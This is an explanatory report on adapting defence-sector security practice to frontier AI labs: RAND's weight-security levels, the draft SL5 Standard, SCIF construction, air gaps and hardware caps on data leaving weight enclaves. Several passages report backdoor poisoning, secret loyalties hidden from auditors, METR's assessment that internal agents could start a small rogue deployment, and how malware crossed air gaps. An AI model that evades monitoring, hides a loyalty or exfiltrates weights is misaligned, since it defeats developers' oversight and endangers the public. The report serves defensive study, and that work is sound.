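# Applying defence-sector safety practices to frontier AI development

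## What high-assurance practice is and how its effect can be judged

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A high-assurance practice is a procedure meant to give strong, checkable grounds for believing that a rare, severe failure will not happen. Armed forces, weapons laboratories and nuclear operators developed most of these practices during the twentieth century. In recent years, researchers, governments and some developers have proposed applying them to AI. An early official list, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), appeared a few days before the first AI Safety Summit and included the security of trained models among its nine headings.

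Most of the practices come from five fields. Nuclear weapons custodians forbid anyone to be alone with a warhead. Naval submarine builders keep records for the parts whose failure could flood the hull. Classified facilities admit only vetted staff and let each of them see only what the job requires. Military aviation authorities clear an aircraft to fly in an approved configuration after engineers have analysed its hazards. Nuclear power operators use several layers of safeguards and answer to an outside regulator. The safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, also came from the British nuclear industry. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates its formal introduction to 1965. The same paper gives the usual reason for thinking the practices might transfer, which is that frontier AI systems are safety-critical in some uses, meaning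 that their failure could kill people or significantly damage property.

### What a developer has to protect

Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, have received the most attention. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, called them an AI developer's crown jewels because they condense everything expensive about making a model, including training runs with a reported cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief can run the model without paying those costs. Doing so takes some knowledge of the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights, and computing that RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. The developer cannot monitor how the stolen copy is used, and nobody can recall it. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable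 models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. RAND's five security levels, which range from protection against amateur attackers to protection against the most capable states, cover only the theft of weights.

An attacker may prefer to alter training code and training data rather than steal them. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) divides such tampering into sabotage, which makes the model worse at its work, and subversion, which makes the model work for the attacker. Sabotage tends to show up in ordinary performance tests, but subversion can stay hidden, for example as a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that lies dormant until a chosen phrase appears. The paper cites an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models ranging from 600 million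 to 13 billion parameters. These models are small by present standards, but it is worrying that the larger ones needed no more malicious documents than the smaller ones.

A more ambitious form of subversion is the secret loyalty, in which a model advances the interests of one person or state without its users knowing. Banerjee and Aarne thought current models were not yet capable of the most elaborate version, in which the model schemes on its own initiative. But according to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, researchers can already train simpler, proof-of-concept loyalties into openly available models and hide them from auditors who look only at the models' outputs.

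Research ideas are harder to protect than weights or code. A weight file runs to terabytes and can be kept on a few guarded machines, whereas an idea may fit into a few sentences. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, report that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so a rival who learns the methods can save years. Experts at their workshop said that some of the most valuable ideas in the field could have leaked through an overheard phone call. A stolen idea is less immediately useful than stolen weights, because the thief still needs chips, data and engineers to exploit it. But it stays useful for longer, because it can improve every later model the thief trains.

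Running agents are both an asset and a hazard. An agent is an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks by using software tools. Developers use agents on their own code and research, which makes an agent an insider, meaning any person or AI agent with authorised access who could do harm, deliberately or not. The specific fear is a rogue deployment, the term METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) uses for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR, an independent evaluator, examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that their agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not make one highly robust against the companies' countermeasures. It expected that robustness to grow substantially within months.

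### Security and safety

Security protects against adversaries who watch the defences and adapt to them, while safety, in the engineering sense, protects against accidents, which can come from a worn part, a misread instruction, or two faults that are harmless separately but not together. Writers on AI often use "safety" for both. The UK government, for instance, defined it as the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI, which includes theft and misuse. The narrower sense is more useful for judging practices, because a measure that works against adversaries may do nothing about accidents, and vice versa. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) accordingly puts information security and unintended system behaviour under separate headings in its proposed audits. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) similarly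 notes that a developer who plans from a catalogue of attackers' techniques will cover only adversaries.

| Practice | What it is | What it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Keeping data, or a running AI model, inside a boundary it should not be able to cross. The strictest form is an air gap, the absence of any network connection to the outside | Both |
| Vetting | Checking people's backgrounds before giving them access | Mainly security |
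| Compartmentation | Dividing secrets so that each person sees only what their work requires | Security only |
| Two-person rule | Requiring two authorised people for a sensitive act, so that neither can do it alone | Both |
| Change control | Altering nothing in an approved system (the baseline) without review, authorisation and a record | Both |
| Red-team exercise | Having a team play the attacker against real defences | Mainly security |
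| Hazard analysis | Working out beforehand how equipment, software and people could combine to cause harm | Mainly safety |
| Safety case | Arguing from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use | Safety by origin |

The two aims can also conflict. Compartmentation keeps spies from seeing the whole design, but it also restricts honest engineers, who might otherwise have noticed a fault.

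AI agents can raise problems of both safety, which deals with accidents, and security, which deals with deliberate attacks. If an agent pursues a goal nobody gave it, the developer would see any harm as an accident, since no one intended it. But if the agent looks for gaps in the monitoring, it is acting as an attacker would, and a safeguard designed only for random faults may not stop it. A developer therefore has to meet the standard of security for such agents, even when the purpose is safety.

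Both traditions respond to uncertainty with defence in depth, which Ee and colleagues trace through nuclear power and cybersecurity. They quote the US nuclear regulator's statement that "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon". Defence in depth works to the extent that the layers fail independently. In a common-cause failure, a single cause defeats several safeguards at once, such as when an intruder uses one stolen administrator's password to open the vault, silence the alarm and edit the log.

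### Three kinds of evidence

The most natural evidence comes from records kept before and after an organisation adopted a practice, such as the US Navy's count of submarines lost before and after it set up its submarine safety programme in 1963. Such records cover real operations and the severe outcome that people care about. Their weakness is that equipment improves, crews train differently and the work itself shifts over the same years. Organisations also tend to adopt strict practices straight after a disaster, when the next few years would probably have looked better anyway. Chance can also mislead when events are rare. A fleet that loses vessels at random, averaging one every ten years, has about a 37% chance of getting through a given decade without a loss.

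Studies that compare or measure can separate a practice's effect from that of its surroundings. A researcher might compare firms with and without a control, or count how many planted errors a second reviewer catches. Such studies usually measure frequent, mild events because severe failures are too rare to count, so the reader has to judge how far the results apply to a determined state attacker. There are few such studies of ordinary commercial cybersecurity. Woods and Seymour (2023), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, found that no authority collects the evidence and ranks controls by how well they work. In the studies they reviewed, the two measures that consistently worked best were managing the systems an intruder could reach and installing software fixes promptly. Neither finding applies to two-person rules or air gaps. According to the Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs*,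 governments therefore cannot establish from data whether cybersecurity as a whole is getting better or worse.

Investigations of single failures give the most detailed explanation of how a failure happened. A board of inquiry with access to wreckage, logs and witnesses can establish which safeguard failed, who had switched it off, and why nobody objected. It can also refute a claim that a particular arrangement makes failure impossible. However, it cannot establish a failure rate, because it never examines the days when the same weaknesses did no harm. Investigators who know the outcome also tend to find that the warning signs were obvious.

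Much of what people cite about AI developers is expert judgement, which fits none of these headings. RAND drew heavily on interviews with 32 experts for its work on model weights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew heavily on a workshop and follow-up discussions with 20. Their conclusions about which measures would stop which attacker are informed forecasts. These are useful where nobody can run an experiment, but no one has checked most of them against outcomes.

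### What a clean record is worth

Defenders of a practice often point out that nothing has gone wrong since its introduction. Statisticians have a simple way of working out how much that proves. Suppose that each trial fails with probability p, independently of every other trial. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

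p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the bound is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons reporting operations with no complications, and gives it for n above 30.

For ten clean trials, the exact bound is about 26%. The shortcut gives 30%, so it is better kept for larger numbers of trials. Ten successful tests are therefore compatible with a safeguard that fails one time in four. A hundred clean trials lower the bound to about 3%. To support a claim of less than one failure in a thousand, a developer would need about 3,000 clean trials, and for less than one in a million, about three million. The bound is the highest failure rate that the clean trials alone do not rule out, and the true rate may be far lower.

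As O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* explains, the calculation holds only if the trials are independent and the probability of failure stays constant. Weather and metal fatigue can come close to meeting these conditions, but an attacker violates both by learning from failed attempts and trying something else. An attacker also chooses the moment and the weakest point, whereas a tester samples typical ones. A thousand blocked password guesses are almost no evidence about the risk that a foreign service will bribe an administrator, because the bribe is not a draw from the same distribution. Theft is also hard to detect, because a competent thief leaves the record looking clean.

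AI models can break the conditions without any human adversary. A thousand runs of one model share the same weights, so a flaw in those weights may cause every run to fail on the same unusual input. A clean record is also weaker evidence about a new model, because it comes from the model's predecessor.

### What AI developers have published

To apply any of this to AI companies, an outsider would need to know how many thefts were attempted and how far they got, how many unauthorised changes were caught in review, and how many times AI agents were stopped at a boundary, along with the number of opportunities for each. Developers have published little of this data, and mostly describe the controls they have or intend to have.

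Reviews of the industry provide similar evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that had reported on their AI risk management, few of which disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real-world outcomes. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine developers in July 2026. It has an indicator for serious incident reporting, but the entries cover commitments to notify governments, transparency reports and information sharing between companies. The institute found none of these for Mistral. Only five of the nine developers answered its survey. The institute also judged stated commitments an unreliable proxy for practice, citing the gap between what leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI said in public and how their companies behaved.

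METR had more access than most outsiders, including to internal models and non-public information about how the four companies used and monitored them. Its findings are the closest thing to an independent measurement now available. However, METR discloses that each company could redact non-public information about itself and could have left the exercise silently before approving material for publication, so a company with bad results could have kept them from being published.

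Compulsory reporting may add some evidence. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. According to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, the individual reports are exempt from public-records requests, and from 1 January 2027 the office must produce an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. CalMatters (2025) noted that readers will therefore not learn which models were involved. The reporting form must cover the date of the incident, a short description, the reason it qualifies and whether it arose from internal use. The law does not require developers to state which safeguards were in place, or how many attempts or hours of operation the failure occurred in, so the summaries may count failures without giving the information needed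 to calculate a failure rate.

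## Security levels that match protection to the attacker

Because there is too little data to calculate failure rates, developers must choose their protections another way. Defence organisations consider how much harm a loss would do and who is likely to attempt it. The United States classifies information by harm, marking a document Confidential if its disclosure could damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. The marking determines who may read the document, where they may keep it and which networks may carry it. The Pentagon grades commercial cloud services similarly, from Impact Level 2 for public and other low-risk information to Impact Level 6 for information classified up to Secret.

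Attackers are usually most capable where the secrets are most damaging, since foreign intelligence services put the most effort into stealing those. The top level of CMMC, the Pentagon's certification scheme for contractors, is explicitly for those that need to withstand advanced persistent threats. These are well-resourced groups, often working for states, that can stay inside a network for years unnoticed.

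### How RAND built its scale

RAND applied this idea to AI in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Its scale of security levels grades protection only by which attackers it can stop, so developers and governments have to decide which models need which level. RAND first sorted attackers into five categories, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"), from hobbyists to the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities.

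The researchers then compiled 38 attack vectors, which are ways to reach the weights or get closer to them. They included a vector if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully, several experts reported non-public uses, or most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely. The list includes exploiting outdated software, bribing an employee, planting a job candidate and breaking in with weapons. Some attacks are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give its owner full remote control of a device.

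Experts next scored each vector from 1 to 5 for each category of attacker. Each score was an estimate of how likely the category's most capable attacker was to succeed, in a single operation, against an average technology company with ordinary defences. RAND generally put each security measure in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the attack it was meant to stop. Eight vectors scored 1 for every category up to criminal syndicates and higher for states, so a company that plans only for criminals has no reason to defend against those vectors. After further rounds of consultation, RAND published a benchmark for each level, listing the minimum measures a system would probably need. Each benchmark includes the ones below it.

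| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples of what the benchmark adds | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers attacking at random | Multifactor authentication, software updates, basic staff training | None specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers, logs of sensitive actions, outside security reviews | None specified |
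| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Restricted interfaces to the weights, an insider threat programme, elite red teams | Two |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated weight storage, hardware limits on output rate, occasional integrity tests of employees | Four |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, very few trusted suppliers | Eight |

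SL3 is the first level that covers insiders, whom RAND considered one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. Its main theme is giving attackers fewer points to target. The developer keeps the weights on dedicated devices under central control, and authorised staff work with them only through software that makes copying difficult. More than one person must approve sensitive access. People and automated systems watch for unusual activity, and frequent checks compare each machine with a "gold image", a stored copy of its approved configuration. An elite outside team with access to the system's design and code tests its defences by attacking it, and also tests what an insider could do. The developer also sets up honeypots, which are decoys that honest employees have no reason to touch.

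At SL5, weights that are not serving customers sit on a network with no connection to the outside world. The hardware disables most communication, and nobody has access without supervision. The developer makes its own software and hardware or buys them from an extremely reliable source. Every model computation takes the same time, because variations in timing can reveal what a machine is doing. Executives and people who handle sensitive material receive personal protection. Overall security must match that given to Top Secret intelligence held in restricted compartments. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, partly because some of the equipment did not exist, and that achieving it would probably require help from national security agencies. It left the protection of models that customers reach over the internet to future research on specialised hardware.

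RAND defines SL1 to SL4 by the attackers a system can "likely thwart", but attaches no probability to "likely". The scores behind the levels also apply to a single operation, and RAND notes that many attempts raise the attacker's overall chance of success. For example, a defence that stops each independent attempt with 95% probability has a 64% chance of failing at least once in 20 attempts (1 − 0.95^20). The states and groups in OC4 can each mount more than 100 operations a year, though presumably against many targets.

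### The SL5 Standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025, is trying to turn the top level, SL5, into a specification that a company could build to. It published a preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026, with contributions from security staff at AI developers, government specialists and data-centre companies. The draft describes the attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 people with skills years ahead of anything public, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The task force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to, but does not ask them to operate at that level now.

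The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. Many controls in the catalogue contain blanks for each organisation to fill in, and an overlay fills them in for a particular purpose and adds guidance. One control requires organisations to enforce their own policies on where information may flow. The overlay specifies that data from outside must stay in a separate staging area until it has passed screening for content designed to corrupt or manipulate AI models. A company that already follows the catalogue can therefore see what SL5 would add. The June 2026 version of the draft has 43 controls in 10 families, such as access control and supply chain risk management. The controls include an air-gapped network in specially constructed buildings, five tiers of staff vetting, and dual authorisation for operations on the weights.

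Thiergart and colleagues limited the draft to measures that take years to prepare, and AI chips illustrate why. SL5 requires chips that can keep their memory private even from the computer that hosts them. In NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, this isolation depends on the host's main processor, and the makers of commercial chips do not plan for physical attacks on them. New security features take years to develop, so a developer that wants them in 2029 has to persuade the manufacturer while the chip is still being designed. Government help might take just as long to arrange. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's work on the original scale, proposed a national programme covering hardware, software, personnel and facilities.

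Unlike RAND's scale, the draft covers tampering, disruption and the theft of research ideas as well as the theft of weights. Banerjee and Aarne want protection against tampering at the lower levels too. They recommend that NIST, the US standards agency, define three voluntary levels of it, with the second aimed at the same attackers as SL4. These levels would include tracking where training data came from and fingerprinting each version of a model.

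The draft is deliberately incomplete in other respects. It leaves most of the controls in existing high-security baselines, including those for Impact Level 6, to later versions, so a company could implement all 43 controls and still be well short of SL5. It has no measures specific to misaligned AI, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, although Thiergart and colleagues expect defences against states to help against these too. It is mainly meant for a company whose AI models do research internally. A company that also sold access to the same weights would still need a way to serve customers from an isolated network.

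Thiergart and colleagues also could not settle whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, whether anyone can reliably detect manipulated data, or whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand attacks by a state. If the links cannot, staff would have to carry large transfers between sites on physical media, and training one model across several data centres might become impractical.

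### What developers have committed to

RAND did not specify which models need which level, but one would expect companies' own safety policies to do so. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found twelve published policies in December 2025, and all except the South Korean company Naver's covered the security of model weights. Most set capability thresholds, so security increases as a company's models become more dangerous.

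Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations to the industry. It recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" once models can replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel biological or chemical weapons, or can automate the work of large research teams. Anthropic does not commit unconditionally to following this recommendation. For weapons risks, it plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, a standard from its own earlier scale that is different from RAND's SL3. According to Anthropic's history of the policy (2026), a May 2025 revision excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders compromised by a state, from the attackers that the ASL-3 security standard must stop.

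GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains Anthropic's reasoning that some commitments make sense only if rivals match them, because a company that kept to them alone might fall behind. This argument has some merit for theft, since a thief who cannot get into one company may find a similar model at another with weaker defences. But it fails for a company with a clear lead, because a thief cannot find a comparable model elsewhere. Anthropic's policy partly allows for this. The company promises that if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

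In its public roadmap, Anthropic (2026) aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. In May 2026 the company postponed a project on extreme security practices to speed up these improvements, and said it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes, mostly without the matching physical security, to measure how much the extreme practices would slow its work, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. This order of work fits RAND's advice to master one level before investing in the next, although RAND also advised companies in a hurry to start early on anything that takes years.

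OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, uses two capability thresholds. A model at the High threshold needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical threshold also needs them during development. A critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that the document did not specify how OpenAI would respond to a model reaching Critical. OpenAI supplied some of the detail in August 2026, after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early signs that OpenAI's upcoming model Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described stricter isolation for research work and said that OpenAI would revise the framework.

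OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encryption of the weights, approval by several people, monitoring, staff screening and audits against the commercial standards ISO 27001 and SOC 2. Its security section does not mention RAND's levels, so readers don't learn how strong an attacker these controls are meant to stop.

The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which METR listed, ties protection to Critical Capability Levels, the levels of ability at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

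Informed observers have placed developers low on RAND's scale. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), no company met SL3 in July 2025, which would mean none could be expected to stop a criminal syndicate or a malicious employee. The SL5 Task Force judged in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice did not reach SL5, and that developers would probably not get there before AI could automate AI research. The first assessment is more than a year old, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since reported new controls. Outsiders cannot easily update it because developers have good reason to keep the details of their defences secret. Anthropic, for example, redacts its public roadmap partly to avoid helping attackers.

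### Whether the measures deliver the level

The evidence behind RAND's scale is much stronger on attacks than on defences. Attackers have used the vast majority of the 38 vectors in the real world. But RAND relied on consulting experts to forecast which measures would stop each class of attacker, and did not build a system to each benchmark and attack it.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3, but they disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously obstruct the most capable states. Some also insisted that weights could be secure only if the number of people with access fell to the low tens, which others called unnecessary or unworkable. The experts found it easier to agree on which measures belonged in a benchmark than on which improved security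 most, so a developer that cannot afford the full list has little guidance on what to drop. The two practices that did best in Woods and Seymour's review, managing the systems an intruder can reach and installing fixes promptly, already appear in RAND's two lowest levels. The case for the expensive measures at higher levels depends far more on expert opinion.

A company could conceivably test SL3 by building a system to the benchmark and hiring a team with the skills of a criminal syndicate to try to steal the weights. But a few failed attempts would prove little, and the team could not lawfully threaten an employee's family. SL5 would be harder to test, because only a few governments could act as the attacker and they would be reluctant to reveal their best methods.

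RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security, which is a reason for caution about SL5, the top of the scale. SL5 requires the kind of protection those agencies use. It also has other requirements, so the breaches do not show that it would fail, but they help to explain why RAND defined it only as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations.

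The scores may also be out of date. They estimate what attackers could do in 2024, and RAND warned that some might change substantially. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that Astra, with suitable tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many strongly defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. RAND had treated access to large numbers of unknown flaws as a strength of states, and as a reason for requiring four independent layers at SL4. A criminal group with such a model and no safeguards on it might be able to do much of what RAND expected only of states. A company that meets the 2024 benchmark for SL3 may therefore no longer be protected from the attackers that SL3 is supposed to stop.

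### Compliance and security

Critics of such scales worry that companies will work through the list instead of looking for their own weaknesses, and RAND accepts that an overly prescriptive framework can have this effect. The danger is serious because strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another. If there is a spare copy of the weights on a poorly protected machine, a thief can steal that copy and avoid the guards, encryption and monitoring around the main one.

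RAND replies that flexible frameworks have a worse problem. When each organisation sets its own requirements, two companies facing the same attacker can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what they need. That may be acceptable if a company risks only its own money, but a stolen model could endanger people who had no say in the decision. Governments and the public need common terms for asking how well a model is protected. RAND also defines each level by the attackers a system should stop, and presents the measures as a starting point that security teams should adapt. By this definition, a company that implements every measure but would still lose its weights to a criminal syndicate has not reached SL3.

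The reply is persuasive as long as somebody tests the result. An auditor can confirm that a company keeps access logs far more easily than they can confirm that a syndicate could not steal its weights. If regulators or customers start to require a level, they will therefore probably check the list rather than test for theft. The best safeguard is to include attempted theft in the requirement, as RAND does at SL4, where the benchmark includes automated and manual attempts to get the weights out.

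## Isolated buildings and networks

At the top of RAND's scale, model weights sit on an isolated network with the protection that governments give their most closely held intelligence. In the United States, that intelligence stays in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room or building that an official has accredited for the purpose. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, holds every SCIF to the same physical and technical requirements under its directive ICD 705, *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010). ODNI's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010) specifies what each part of the building must achieve, and ODNI's *IC Tech Specs for Const and Mgmt of SCIFs* gives measurements down to the spacing of the screws.

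### How a secure building works

Anyone who builds a wall could hide a microphone in it, so security measures start before construction, when the accrediting official approves the design. The builders should be US companies employing US citizens or permanent residents, and the site's security plan may include random searches at the gate.

The walls, floor and ceiling form a closed box, built so that anyone who breaks through leaves visible damage. The standard wall has three layers of plasterboard with staggered joints. If staff leave secret papers out overnight and the surrounding site has no security of its own, the wall also needs steel mesh or plywood. Large air ducts have steel bars or grilles across them. Designers avoid windows where they can, and any windows near the ground need alarms.

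Soundproofing must also keep anyone outside from understanding loud speech, though they may hear it faintly. ODNI notes that this rule is meant to prevent accidental overhearing, not deliberate interception with equipment.

Computers and cables also give off faint radio signals, which an eavesdropper can sometimes use to reconstruct what a machine is processing. The countermeasures, known as TEMPEST, include metal foil inside the walls and non-conducting breaks in pipes that might carry a signal out. A certified specialist decides which of them a site needs, preferably early, because shielding costs much more to add to a finished building. *Modernizing the Secure Area* (Fisher, 2026) calls a properly built SCIF immune to even the most sophisticated eavesdropping. That claim goes further than ODNI's own documents, which leave radio shielding to the specialist's judgement and set sound rules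 to guard against people listening without equipment.

Staff normally enter through one main door. ODNI prefers to have a cleared person at the entrance who recognises everyone. Otherwise, an automated system must check any two of a badge, a PIN and a physical feature such as a fingerprint. The manufacturer must certify in writing that the system admits an unauthorised person no more than once in 10,000 attempts and turns away an authorised one no more than once in 1,000. When the room is empty, a combination lock and an alarm protect it. Guards must respond within 15 minutes if the secrets are in approved safes, or within five if they are left out and there is no outer layer of security.

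Calculators are allowed inside, but smartphones count as high risk because they can record and transmit. The accrediting official may admit a smartphone only if the government or a contractor owns it and countermeasures reduce the risk to low. Thumb drives are also on the list of restricted technologies.

### Getting data across an air gap

An air gap blocks access from the internet, the route that most attackers use. But the isolated network still needs software updates and new data, and its users need to export their results.

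One solution is a one-way link, often called a data diode. It sends light down a fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so nothing can travel back. The direction depends on the threat. An inward link lets updates in and keeps secrets from leaving, although malware can still arrive with the updates. With an outward link, a power station can publish its instrument readings without letting anyone send commands to its controls, but this would be a poor choice for protecting secrets.

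The other solution is to have someone carry a disc or drive across. Careful organisations allow only drives they own and have registered, and scan each one on a separate machine before it goes in. ODNI requires approval before anyone copies data to removable media in the areas of a SCIF set aside for discussing compartmented material.

### The version for AI

The SL5 Standard, the draft specification for RAND's top level, adopts most of this. Thiergart and colleagues require every machine with a network path to protected information to be in a "Red Zone" built to the applicable parts of ICD 705. Which parts apply depends on which threats most concern the company. Soundproofing, for example, does much more to protect research ideas that someone might overhear than to protect model weights.

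The draft is stricter than the SCIF rules in places. It bans cameras, microphones and video conferencing throughout, and windows unless a safety code requires them. Several sites can share the isolated network over encrypted links. Each link passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one does not expose the traffic.

This network contains smaller "weight enclaves", which hold the most sensitive models and everything that needs direct access to their weights, including training, running the models, and studying their internal workings. Each enclave occupies a single site, and no network connects one enclave directly to another.

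Only approved code runs in an enclave. Engineers test a program, then sign it with a cryptographic key, and the AI chips check the signature before running it. Nobody may program interactively inside the enclave by typing commands and looking at the results. An attacker who controls the host computer might still combine several approved operations into a sequence that leaks data, and Thiergart and colleagues report that current chips cannot prevent this. They suggest either chips that check the order of operations or larger blocks of code that engineers have verified as a whole.

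The rest of the isolated network has looser controls so that research can move quickly. AI models there can write and run their own experiments in confined environments with limited privileges, without full human review of the code.

The last barrier is a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. Hardware enforces it, so it should hold even if an intruder controls the software and nobody has noticed. The limit depends on the weights being far larger than anything the company legitimately needs to send out. A company can save capacity by discarding a model's intermediate reasoning and sending out only its answers, or by summarising results before they leave.

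### The arithmetic of the cap

The time needed to copy a model through the limit is

time = (number of parameters × bits per parameter) ÷ (bits per second)

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 2 bytes (16 bits) each, is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Copying it takes about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second and about 185 days at 1 megabit per second. A thief willing to accept some loss of quality could first compress the weights to 4 bits each, which cuts both times to a quarter. The last column of the table shows how much ordinary text the same link could carry, assuming four bytes per token.

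| Cap | Full copy (2 terabytes) | 4-bit copy (0.5 terabytes) | Text the link can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours | 31 million tokens per second |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days | 31,000 tokens per second |
| 100 kilobits per second | 5.1 years | 1.3 years | 3,100 tokens per second |

These times are for a thief who uses the whole link. Someone who used only a tenth of it, to hide the theft among other traffic, would need ten times as long. On the other hand, if a company keeps the same model in two enclaves, an intruder in both could take half the weights through each link. A model with a tenth of the parameters would also take a tenth of the time to steal.

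If nobody notices the theft, a cap works only if it delays the thief until the model is no longer worth stealing. If that takes a year, the cap would have to be about 127 kilobits per second to make stealing a 4-bit copy take that long. This allows around 4,000 tokens of text per second, which might be enough for a modest group of researchers reading results. It would be very tight for a company running thousands of AI agents whose output has to leave the enclave, and far too low for one serving the public. Thiergart and colleagues list the choice of threshold among their open questions.

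Even a well-chosen cap on outgoing data protects little besides the model's weights. A research idea is small enough that it would get through in a fraction of a second. The model's answers are also allowed out, and a rival who collected enough of them could train another model to imitate it.

Anthropic has used a version of the idea since May 2025, when it introduced its ASL-3 protections. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary" limits on the flow of data out of the systems that hold the company's weights, and calls them one of its more experimental controls. Unusual traffic alerts Anthropic's security systems, which can then block the transfer. The company expected to lower the limits until a thief would struggle to finish stealing the weights before being caught. This scheme depends on detection, whereas the SL5 cap is meant to work without it. As a side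 benefit, engineers had to find out what data was leaving and why. ASL-3 did not aim to protect against state attackers.

Anthropic gave no figure for the limit, so outsiders cannot put it into the formula. The company described the limit as a step towards keeping weights on air-gapped networks, if that becomes necessary.

### The record against states

Two attacks showed that air gaps can fail. In 2008, malware called Agent.BTZ spread through US military networks, including classified ones. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, wrote in 2010 that the infection began with a flash drive in a laptop at a base in the Middle East. The Pentagon banned such drives for more than a year. Stuxnet, which came to light in 2010, infected the computers controlling uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, although they had no internet connection, and destroyed centrifuges. Press reports attribute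 Stuxnet to the United States and Israel.

The Slovak security company ESET (2021) compared all 17 sets of malware, spanning 15 years, that were then publicly known to have been built to cross air gaps. All of them used USB drives to carry data across and attacked Windows computers. More than three quarters relied on malicious shortcut or autorun files on the drive. About half could only bring data out, so the attacker could not send new instructions. Four of the 17 emerged in the first half of 2020.

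In most of these schemes, the attacker first infected an ordinary internet-connected computer and waited for an employee to plug in a drive that would later go to the isolated side. The employee usually had no idea, though in rarer cases someone on site seems to have helped deliberately. The air gap failed at the one place where the organisation itself allowed data to cross. Old software often made the intruder's work easier. Microsoft fixed more than ten critical flaws in the handling of shortcut files over a decade, but an isolated computer gets a fix only when somebody brings it in.

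Isolation still appears to keep out weaker attackers. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group with air gap capable tools targets systems in Europe* (2024) reports that only advanced persistent threat groups have built tools for attacking isolated networks so far, because breaching one takes far more resources than breaching a connected network. This helps a developer worried about criminals, though AI models that are good at hacking may reduce the resources needed. Against states, the cases show that an air gap is not enough by itself. A failure rate cannot be calculated from them, and the count of 17 is probably too low, because security companies learn about new malware from reports that their products send back, and isolated computers send none. Several of the tools ran for years before anyone exposed them.

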